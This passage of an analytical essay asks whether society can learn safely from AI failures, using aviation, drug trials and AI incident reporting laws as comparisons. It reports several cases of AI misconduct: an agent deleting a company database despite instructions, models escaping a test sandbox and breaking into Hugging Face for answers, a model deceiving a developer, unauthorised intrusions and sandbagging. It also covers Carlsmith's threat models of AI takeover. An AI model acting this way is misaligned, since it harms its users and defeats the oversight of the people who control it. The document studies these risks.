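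Officials had some reason to accept that number for a while. Boeing was already rewriting the software, and only a few hundred of the several thousand planned aircraft were flying, so the expected number of crashes in the next few months was well below one. In the meantime, they relied on pilots who had been warned about the failure to recognise it and switch off the stabiliser's power. Boeing had made a similar assumption when it designed MCAS, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. Congressional staff recounted this in their 2020 report on the aircraft's design and certification, along with Boeing's strong financial reasons to avoid any change that would require simulator training, including a promise to pay Southwest Airlines up to $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed it.

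On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. A faulty reading from one sensor had again set off MCAS. The crew followed the instructions to switch off the stabiliser's power, but the engines were still near take-off thrust and the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days. When the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared readings from two sensors, activated only once per event and could no longer overpower the pilots.

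People repaired the wrong parts after the Elba crash. After the Lion Air crash they identified the right part, but they took too long to repair it and relied too much on a temporary measure. The optimistic argument about AI depends on developers avoiding both mistakes. The 737 MAX case suggests that a correct diagnosis does not help much if withdrawing the product is expensive and the estimated risk looks tolerable for a few more months.

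### Raising the dose in steps

Aviation mostly learns from accidents it tried to prevent. Drug developers have to take some risk on purpose, because at some point a person has to be the first to take a new drug. They try to keep the first harms small. (Participants in these trials also consent to the risk, which airline passengers do not do in the same sense.)

A phase I trial is usually the first test of a drug in people, and its main purpose is to find out which doses are safe. Before the trial, researchers give the drug to animals to find the highest dose that does no noticeable harm. They convert this into an equivalent human dose and usually divide it by at least ten to get a starting dose. A small group of people takes that dose, and if they stay well, another group takes a higher one, and so on.

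Cancer researchers have traditionally used a rule called "3+3" to decide when to stop. Three patients receive a dose. If none of them has a serious reaction within a set period, often three or four weeks, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if all of those three escape. If two or more patients react, the dose is too high. For a dose that causes a serious reaction within the period in a proportion *p* of patients, the chance of moving on to a higher dose is

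(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³.

The trial moves on to the next dose about 91 percent of the time if one patient in ten would react to the current dose, but only 17 percent of the time if half would. The rule screens doses reasonably well, given that it needs at most six people per dose.

But *p* covers only the reactions that appear within the period. Suppose a dose will eventually poison half the patients, but only a tenth of these cases appear in that time. Then *p* is 0.05, and the trial moves to a higher dose 97 percent of the time. The rule also can't protect the first group if the starting dose is already dangerous. Both problems have occurred in real trials.

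### Fialuridine and TGN1412

Fialuridine was an antiviral drug that looked promising against chronic hepatitis B. In studies lasting two and then four weeks, it had reduced the amount of virus in patients. In March 1993, the US National Institutes of Health began a trial in which 15 patients were to take it for 24 weeks, at either 0.10 or 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day. These doses were no higher than patients had already taken in the four-week study, but the treatment was to last six times as long.

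In the thirteenth week, one patient's liver failed. The researchers stopped the trial at once, but several other patients got worse even after they stopped taking the drug. Seven of the 15 patients developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived with liver transplants. The drug had entered the DNA of their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply energy, and the damage had built up for weeks without obvious symptoms. The usual animal tests had not revealed this danger. Researchers later found that human mitochondria have a transporter that lets the drug in, which mouse mitochondria lack.

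Earlier, some patients in the shorter trials had fallen ill or died after the treatment ended, and doctors had blamed the patients' existing illnesses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the trials together and concluded that the researchers had accepted such explanations too readily. In 1994 it proposed stricter rules for reporting harm in drug trials, so that sponsors would look at deaths and side effects across all their studies and consider the drug as a possible cause.

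The German company TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody that activated certain immune cells, and hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune disease. On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, and two more received a placebo. Staff infused the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before the first became ill. Within about 90 minutes they had a violent immune reaction, and within a day all six were in intensive care with several organs failing. They survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

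The company had set the starting dose by dividing a safe monkey dose by a very large number, but the monkey results hardly applied to people. Laboratory work later found that the relevant immune cells in these monkeys lack the molecule the antibody acts on, so the drug could not set off the same reaction in them. An expert group appointed by the British government made two main recommendations for testing high-risk drugs. Researchers should base the starting dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, as well as on what animals tolerate, and they should give the drug to one person and wait before giving it to others. The European Medicines Agency put similar advice into a guideline in 2007. Another company later tested the same antibody in people, starting at a thousandth of the London dose, without a repeat of the disaster.

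The new rules did not prevent every later accident. In January 2016, volunteers in Rennes, France, were taking repeated doses of the experimental drug BIA 10-2474, after several groups had taken lower doses without serious trouble. One man went into hospital in the evening, and the staff gave the rest of his group their next dose the following morning. He died, and several of the others suffered neurological injuries. European regulators revised the guideline again in 2017, giving more attention to repeated doses and to when a trial has to stop.

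Even so, the method mostly works. Thousands of drugs have gone through phase I, and disasters like these are rare. Dose escalation also kept the failures small. It did not protect the patients in the fialuridine trial, but there were only 15 of them, and without the trial thousands of people might have taken the drug.

### Hospitals

Ordinary hospital care has improved much more slowly. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. It pointed to aviation as a model and called for halving errors within five years.

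That did not happen, as far as anyone can tell. Landrigan and colleagues (2010) found about 25 harms per 100 admissions in patients' records from ten North Carolina hospitals between 2002 and 2007, with no clear decline. Bates and colleagues (2023) found harm in almost a quarter of admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, and judged that roughly a quarter of these harms were preventable. Harms did fall for some groups of patients. In a large national sample, Eldridge and colleagues (2022) found that harms to heart attack patients fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 hospital stays between 2010 and 2019, with similar falls for pneumonia, heart failure and major surgery.

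Learning from accidents is harder for hospitals than for airlines. Patients are already ill, so it is often unclear whether an error or the disease harmed them. The same difficulty hid the first signs of fialuridine's toxicity. Errors also usually harm one patient at a time, across thousands of hospitals with different equipment and practices, and most errors get no outside investigation.

Progress has been fastest where hospitals could count one specific kind of event. In the mid-2000s, intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short list of hygiene steps for inserting catheters into large veins, and bloodstream infections from the catheters fell by up to two thirds over 18 months. These infections had an agreed definition and a known cause, and the same steps worked in unit after unit.

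### How much of this carries over to AI

Staged release of AI models, such as OpenAI's iterative deployment, partly resembles dose escalation. But drug researchers can measure a dose in milligrams, while there is no agreed unit for how much more dangerous one model is than the last. A harm that builds up slowly could also go unnoticed until several newer models are in use, as fialuridine's toxicity went unnoticed in two short trials.

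The features that made aviation good at learning carry over to AI unevenly:

- Units are identical, and here AI has the advantage. Every copy of a model has exactly the same internal settings, whereas two aircraft only come close. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace every copy in a day. The same uniformity means that a fault is in every copy from the start, and nobody can recall copies that users have downloaded.
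- Recorders carry over quite well. Developers can log everything that a model reads and writes, and they can rerun it on the same input thousands of times, which no crash investigator can do with an aircraft.
- Physics is stable, and AI models are not. Aluminium cracks today for the same reasons as in 1954, so engineers could apply the Comet's lessons to later aircraft. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a lesson about one may not hold for the next. A fuselage also can't recognise a test, as some AI models can.
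- Independent investigators are mostly missing. No equivalent of the NTSB examines AI failures in general, with the power to demand logs from a developer.
- Comparable events are scarce. Aviation authorities broadly agree on what a crash is, even if their counts differ. An AI incident could be a car crash, a faked video or a chatbot's bad medical advice.

The comparison between AI logs and flight recorders has limits. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies deploying AI may not be able to monitor everything users give a model to read. Logging users' conversations also raises privacy problems. When several AI agents work together, their memory systems may not keep enough information to trace which agent caused a failure.

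The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near harm from AI, was modelled on aviation's databases. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents that it held in March 2025 and concluded that it falls short of that model. Its entries come mainly from news stories, which seldom contain the technical detail that a developer would need to avoid the same mistake. In 2023 the database's editors began to collect official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8 percent of new incidents have one. Even when the same company had built and deployed the system, so that it was clear who was responsible, the company often gave no formal response.

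One exception supports the aviation model. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the accident fell under transport rules, and official investigators published detailed findings. Richards and colleagues cite a later study that used the reports on that crash to identify 24 separate sources of risk. The technology was as new and complicated as in other AI incidents, but in this case somebody had the authority to investigate.

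The data has other weaknesses. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AI Incident Database with a similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository. Both depend on volunteers, and neither gives anyone an incentive to report. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and the two collections had only six types of information in common. A rise in the number of entries could therefore mean that AI is causing more harm, or just that a volunteer had more time to submit reports. Nobody can use these entries to calculate a rate like aviation's accidents per million departures.

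Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses either. This is a serious gap because people notice many things that automatic monitors miss. In an analysis they cite of generative AI cloud services, humans reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. An AI company's engineer who sees a model get around a restriction is in much the same position as the airline crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974. The company may warn its own staff, but its competitors have no routine way to hear about it.

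Some AI failures may never look like an incident. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the most important ones are often plausible, gradual and spread across several systems and people. For example, a company might rely on an AI system's summaries until the staff who would have caught its errors no longer have the time or skill to check them. There would be no crash to investigate. The paper sets out a framework and does not measure how common such failures are, but the hospital record makes the worry credible because it shows that errors that blend into ordinary work are hard to count and slow to go away.

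### What the new laws require

Regulators have started to make some reporting compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list what counts:

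- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

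New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to report such incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Both laws also require developers to publish their safety frameworks.

Only the clause on deception covers anything like a near miss, since the others require actual harm. Even that clause excludes deception during evaluations designed to bring it out. Developers found deception in OpenAI's o1 and early versions of Claude Opus 4 during tests, so a similar finding today would probably not have to be reported. Without this exception, a duty to report every bad test result might discourage developers from testing hard. Aviation dealt with the same problem by protecting the people who report instead.

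The European Union's AI Act is narrower because its definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has already happened, not near misses. Reporting deadlines range from two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other cases.

SB 53 does not create an investigator like the NTSB. The FAA can order a repair to every aircraft of a given type, but SB 53 gives California no similar power over copies of an AI model. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated summaries of reported incidents once a year. That may be too slow to prevent a repeat, since the 1974 crash near Dulles came six weeks after the near miss there.

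## Does a system's weakness limit the harm its failures cause?

Investigators and reporting rules can help only if society survives the failures they deal with. Optimists think society would survive the failures of weak AI systems, because a system can't cause harm that is beyond its abilities. A model that knows too little biology to design a virus will not start a pandemic by designing one, and people can be sure of this without understanding or trusting the aims it picked up in training.

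This reasoning applies to harm that a system causes through its own skill. But a system can also trigger harm through something already dangerous, such as a stock exchange or a nuclear arsenal, and doing so may take very little skill.

### The inability argument

Developers use the optimists' reasoning in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. One argument that the diamond is safe, called the inability argument, is that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. A developer who makes this argument claims that the system could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed.

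To support the claim, a team of testers lists ways the system, or people using it, could cause a disaster. Testing these directly would be dangerous, so the team designs safer proxy tasks that a system would have to be able to do in order to cause the disaster. For example, a system that can't open an account on a website for odd jobs is unlikely to earn enough money online to support itself. The testers then train the system on demonstrations of the proxy tasks. If it still fails, they have some reason to think that it lacks the ability and isn't hiding it. The developer also has to argue that the system won't acquire the ability after release, and that outsiders won't think of much better ways to cause harm than the testers did.

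Clymer and colleagues thought developers could use this argument straight away and that it could be strong enough on its own. But they expected it to stop working before AI could do half of the cognitive work in a large economy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly predicted that early safety cases would rely on systems' inability to cause serious harm, and that later ones would need other arguments because systems would have gained that ability.

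Anthropic's published documents show this shift under way. In 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the release of a model with standard safeguards if the model's abilities were far enough below certain thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. In its risk report on that model, Anthropic still argued partly from inability, citing the model's limited skill at long software tasks and limited ability to reason without writing the reasoning down.

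By August 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a narrower kind of inability. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the company's risk report of that month, the report's most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose. Much of the report's remaining argument follows from this claim. If the models can't misbehave in secret, the fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker than the one about the infant robber because it allows that a model might do damage and relies on people noticing in time.

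### What sets the size of triggered harm

The 737 MAX's MCAS software was far simpler than any chatbot, but it could bring down an aircraft because of its access, meaning the tools, permissions, data and physical systems available to it.

Access sets a ceiling on the harm, because a system can't destroy what it can't reach, directly or through other people and machines. Below the ceiling, a rough formula gives the main factors:

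harm = the smaller of *V* and *n* × *r* × *h* × *t*

- *V* is the value of everything within the system's reach.
- *n* is the number of copies making the same mistake.
- *r* is how many harmful actions each copy takes per minute.
- *h* is the average harm per action.
- *t* is the number of minutes until somebody stops it.

None of these quantities measures intelligence. A more skilled system may increase some of them by extending its own reach or avoiding detection, but a very simple program can score high on all of them if people connect it to the wrong thing.

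On 1 August 2012, a trading program malfunctioned at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. According to the US securities regulator's order on the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a technician had copied new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had later moved the part that counted completed trades and never retested the old function. When new orders activated the function, it kept buying and selling long after it had filled them.

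The server received 212 customer orders and made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, losing Knight more than $460 million. No single trade did much harm, as the average cost was about $115, but the losses grew because the server made about 89,000 trades a minute and wasn't stopped sooner. Staff could have caught the fault earlier. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails that named the faulty function. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

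A group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with another firm, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. The market recovered easily, so the damage to society was limited, but the failure ended Knight as an independent company.

### When people act on the output

A system can trigger enormous harm without direct access to anything dangerous, because people act on what it reports. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Its satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would start with far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the system, which was new.

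The false warning caused no damage. Historians can't say how close the world came to war, because Petrov had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But the system's weakness did nothing to limit the possible harm, and it caused the false warning, since a better system would have recognised the sunlight. The worst outcome depended on the Soviet arsenal and on how far the officers believed the warning. Petrov could doubt a new system more easily than one with ten years of correct reports behind it. People who use AI face the same difficulty, because the more often a system is right, the less reason they have to check it.

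People can also supply abilities that a system lacks. A chatbot can't handle chemicals, but its user may have a laboratory. A system can also seek such help itself. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model used fake online identities to try to trick a developer, whose approval it needed, into approving malicious code. An inability argument based only on tests of what a model can do alone would not cover such cases.

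### Two deletions

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. During a routine task, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent took nine seconds and a single command to destroy the database and the backups stored with it.

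Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the version of events from Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent had found a token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the user's account, far more than the work needed. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent's command took effect immediately.

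Crane at first believed that three months of bookings were gone. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that PocketOS had its data back two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab says Railway recovered all of it. The command had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps emergency copies at another site.

Knight's losses built up over 45 minutes, so a quicker response would have prevented most of them. At PocketOS, a single deletion reached everything the agent could access, so even a perfect alarm would have come too late. Only narrower access beforehand or a way to undo the deletion afterwards could have helped.

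The second deletion happened in Sweden, and people disagree about whether AI caused it. In October 2026, the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of an entire season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* after the production company, Mastiff, gave it access to a server. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that the broadcaster, TV4, denied that an AI agent had acted independently and blamed human error. TV4's programme director said the big problem was that the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the company can re-edit the season from scratch, but the premiere moved from 22 November to the following year.

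If TV4 is right, this was not an AI failure, but it is still worth comparing with PocketOS. In both cases, somebody or something deleted work that a company depended on. One company waited two days and the other has to redo about a year's work because their backups differed. Backups only help with things that people can copy, so they cannot reverse deaths or the disclosure of secrets.

### Many weak systems together

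PocketOS lost its data to one agent, but a popular model runs as many identical copies, which can all make the same mistake at once.

Suppose 10,000 companies each use one copy, and on any given day each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting something important. If the copies fail independently, about ten companies lose data each day and a day with more than thirty losses almost never happens, so hosting companies can plan for the losses. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a software update, triggers the mistake in every copy. On 999 days out of 1,000 nothing happens, and on the remaining day all 10,000 companies lose data. The average is still ten a day, but Railway's staff could hardly give 10,000 customers the full attention they could give one. The long quiet period would also make the system look safer than one that fails every day.

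Clymer and colleagues warn that arguments such as inability are generally impractical to apply to a large collection of AI systems. Testers can show that one copy of a system fails a task, but they learn little from this about what thousands of copies could do together.

Carlsmith applies this to the worst case. He says AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage" if, roughly, an attempt by them to kill or disempower all humans would succeed, and he distinguishes four kinds of this advantage.

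| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for takeover | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries, without help from other agents | Keep the rest of the world powerful enough to resist any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents that are able to coordinate try together | Depend less on AI agents to restrain each other, and stop them from coordinating |
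| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Very hard to prevent, since cutting communication between agents is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Only a unilateral advantage requires any one system to be strong. With the other three, developers could test each system separately, correctly find that none could cause a catastrophe alone, and still have built systems that are dangerous together.

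Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from ever getting a unilateral advantage, and that they might succeed. But the obvious way to restrain a very capable AI hacker is with other capable AI systems. As people rely more on these systems, the systems gain more collective power, and the harm would be greater if they turned against people together.

Agents would not need to communicate to act at around the same time. A war or a natural disaster could give many of them the same opportunity at once, or one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to join in. If one agent escapes from a company and begins copying itself, and another does the same in a different country six months later, people may have regained control before the second escape. People have much less chance of doing so if the two escapes are a few days apart.

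All of this is about what AI systems could do if they sought power, and Carlsmith leaves open how likely they are to seek it. He also points out that some groups of people may already have this kind of collective advantage, though no individual does. It is unclear how much humanity's safety from those groups depends on their good intentions rather than on obstacles in their way, or whether the same obstacles would hold back AI systems.

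### Limits that people build

An optimist can accept everything so far and reply that people decide what a system is connected to. They can narrow its permissions, slow it down, keep backups and release it in stages. If they do this well, the way they deploy the system limits the harm it can do, even if it is capable.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its systems so that every deletion, including one made by an automated command, can be undone for 48 hours. The company also said it would show more clearly how much access each token gives. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) notes that some of this work was still in progress. None of these changes required a better model. If the same agent made the same mistake again, the customer could reverse it within 48 hours.

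Knight could have protected itself just as easily. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit on its total positions. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading, and it ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. At that morning's average pace, an automatic stop at $2 million would have ended the trading within about a second.

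AI developers also limit access in stages. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. The difference in risk therefore came from who could use the model and for what.

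This is a good reply, and it explains why most AI failures so far have done modest damage. But Knight had a limit too, along with a legal duty to control the risks of its automated trading. Limits can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers meant to catch dangerous requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of that name. Convenience also weakens limits. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a token at Railway gave the token too much access.

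A limit's effectiveness also depends on whether it prevents an action or only forbids it. Crane said the PocketOS agent had instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission. The agent broke this rule and afterwards listed the rules it had broken. A token that could not delete anything would have worked better.

More seriously, capable systems can break through the limits. TechTarget lists several cases from the summer of 2026. Two OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, one of which went undetected for months. In several of the summer's cases, the models took advantage of an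 opening somebody had left by mistake.

So a system's weakness does limit harm in one important way, by keeping the other limits in place. Knight's trading program could never have removed a working cap on its own positions. With a system that is good at finding security flaws, *V* in the formula includes whatever the system can break into, as well as what its owner gave it.

### How many current systems are still weak?

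Most AI systems in use, such as spam filters and hospital sepsis predictors, are almost certainly too weak to cause human extinction. It is much harder to be sure of this for the most capable models.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a test of two OpenAI models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute's chief executive said that they had expected the test to hold for much longer.

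The conditions favoured the models: the institute had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Breaking into a company also falls far short of causing a catastrophe. The result therefore doesn't show that these models are strong, but it does weaken the case for calling them weak, which depended partly on their being unable to do things like this.

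Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder than proving that it has one, which developers can do by showing the model using it. Most testing mistakes make a model look weaker than it is. Testers may word the task badly, give the model poor tools or stop too soon. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. Clymer and colleagues add that an advanced system might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

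A model that fails a test without holding back may still be able to pass it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier, easier simulated attack by AISI, which reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 percent, a tester who ran only three attempts would have had about a 34 percent chance of seeing it fail every time. Ten failures in a row would rule out only success rates above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A few dozen attempts are a lot for an expensive test, but a released model may make millions of attempts.

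Tests also stop being useful once models do too well on them. The commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated, so they could no longer show how much further a model's abilities went. The company still rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to leave a safety margin by stopping well short of the dangerous level and forecasting how long it will take to get there. Such forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. AISI measures a model's cyber ability by the length of task it can complete on its own, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber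 capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, a margin meant to last a year would last about seven months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even that trend, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that it was unclear whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

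## Which harms from weak AI systems cannot be undone?

Even an AI system that is certainly too weak to cause a catastrophe can do permanent damage. PocketOS recovered its database within two days after an AI agent deleted it, but if the agent had sent the same records to strangers, no backup would have helped. Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take more money or effort than anyone will spend. The size of a harm doesn't determine whether it is reversible, since a stock market can lose billions and recover within the day, but even a single death is permanent.

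A harm can be irreversible for its victims or for civilisation as a whole. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that people usually distinguish AI's social risks from its existential risks in roughly this way. The optimistic argument requires only that weak systems cause no irreversible harm to civilisation as a whole. Even if people die, society can still investigate and build something safer, as it did after hundreds of plane crashes.

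Critics have reasons to care about the first kind too. People who die don't benefit from the lesson, which raises the question of who should bear such harm. Many small permanent losses might also add up to a large one, as Kasirzadeh worries. And if nobody can withdraw the product that caused the harm, it may keep doing damage after people understand what went wrong.

### Deaths

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to show that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time the system determined that a collision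 was imminent, avoiding it would have taken a stronger braking response than Uber had specified. Uber had also designed the system not to use emergency braking only to lessen an impact. The company relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in, but the operator was looking towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking, and the previous autumn it had cut each car's crew from two people to one. It had some evidence that operators weren't always watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 of them breaking its rule against phones, even though it seldom checked the videos.

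Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later, at lower speeds. It put a second person back in the car, added a camera to monitor the driver's attention and kept Volvo's safety systems on. The new software could predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and it braked in an emergency even when braking could only soften the impact. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, this software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

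The fatal Uber crash is one of the clearest cases of people learning from an AI failure, but Uber did not need a death to learn that people jaywalk. Its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber had trained them for this with motorised dummies.

It is much harder to tell what part chatbots have played in their users' deaths. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others. They also allege that OpenAI made it agreeable to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states share lawyers and that their complaints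 contain long identical passages, so the eight complaints are not independent findings. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

These are allegations, and proving them will be difficult because someone who confides in a chatbot during a crisis may already be very ill. ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide whatever it wrote to them. Saved conversations show what the chatbot wrote but not what the person would have done without it. It is also unclear whether the alleged fault is misalignment. If OpenAI deliberately made the model flattering to keep people using it, the model was doing what its developer intended.

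When nobody can undo a harm, courts usually award money instead, but the defendant may be unable to pay. Character.AI ran a service where people talked to chatbots that played characters. Several families sued it, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as causes. The lawsuits were therefore only part of the trouble, and the company also struggled to earn revenue, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). People with claims against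 a bankrupt company often have to share whatever is left, so a family could win its case and still receive little.

### Published models and leaked data

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people download, and users can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. Publishing also has benefits, because outside researchers can study the model closely and users don't have to rely on one company to keep it available.

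One early case is GPT-2, which OpenAI published in full in November 2019 after first withholding it. Carlini and colleagues (2021) later got the model to repeat passages of its training text word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Kasirzadeh cites this work and lists the leaking of personal data among AI's social risks. The text came from public web pages, but some of it had since disappeared from the web and remained in GPT-2. Because people had already downloaded the model, nobody could remove the text from every copy.

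The harm in this case was probably small. Publishing the model made the fault permanent, but Carlini and colleagues could have found it in a model that OpenAI kept on its own servers, because they only needed to give the model text and see the probability it assigned to each next word.

Some leaks are more permanent than others. A patient can't replace a leaked diagnosis the way a bank can replace a leaked password in minutes, and every extra copy of the diagnosis makes the leak harder to contain.

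The harm from a weak model stays limited even if its weights are published and can't be recalled. But a developer may underestimate what a model can do. The developer can correct that mistake by restricting access only if it hosts the model itself, so it needs a much wider safety margin before publishing the weights.

Other people also build on what a developer releases. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the open releases of Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models as examples of early choices that shape how the technology develops. He calls the general pattern lock-in, meaning that a choice becomes hard to reverse because so many people have organised their work around it. The same can happen with a model the developer hosts, but the developer can still switch it off.

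### What later models learn

AI developers train new models largely on text from the internet, and a growing share of that text comes from older models. A weak system's failures can therefore carry over into newer models and persist after the system itself is no longer used.

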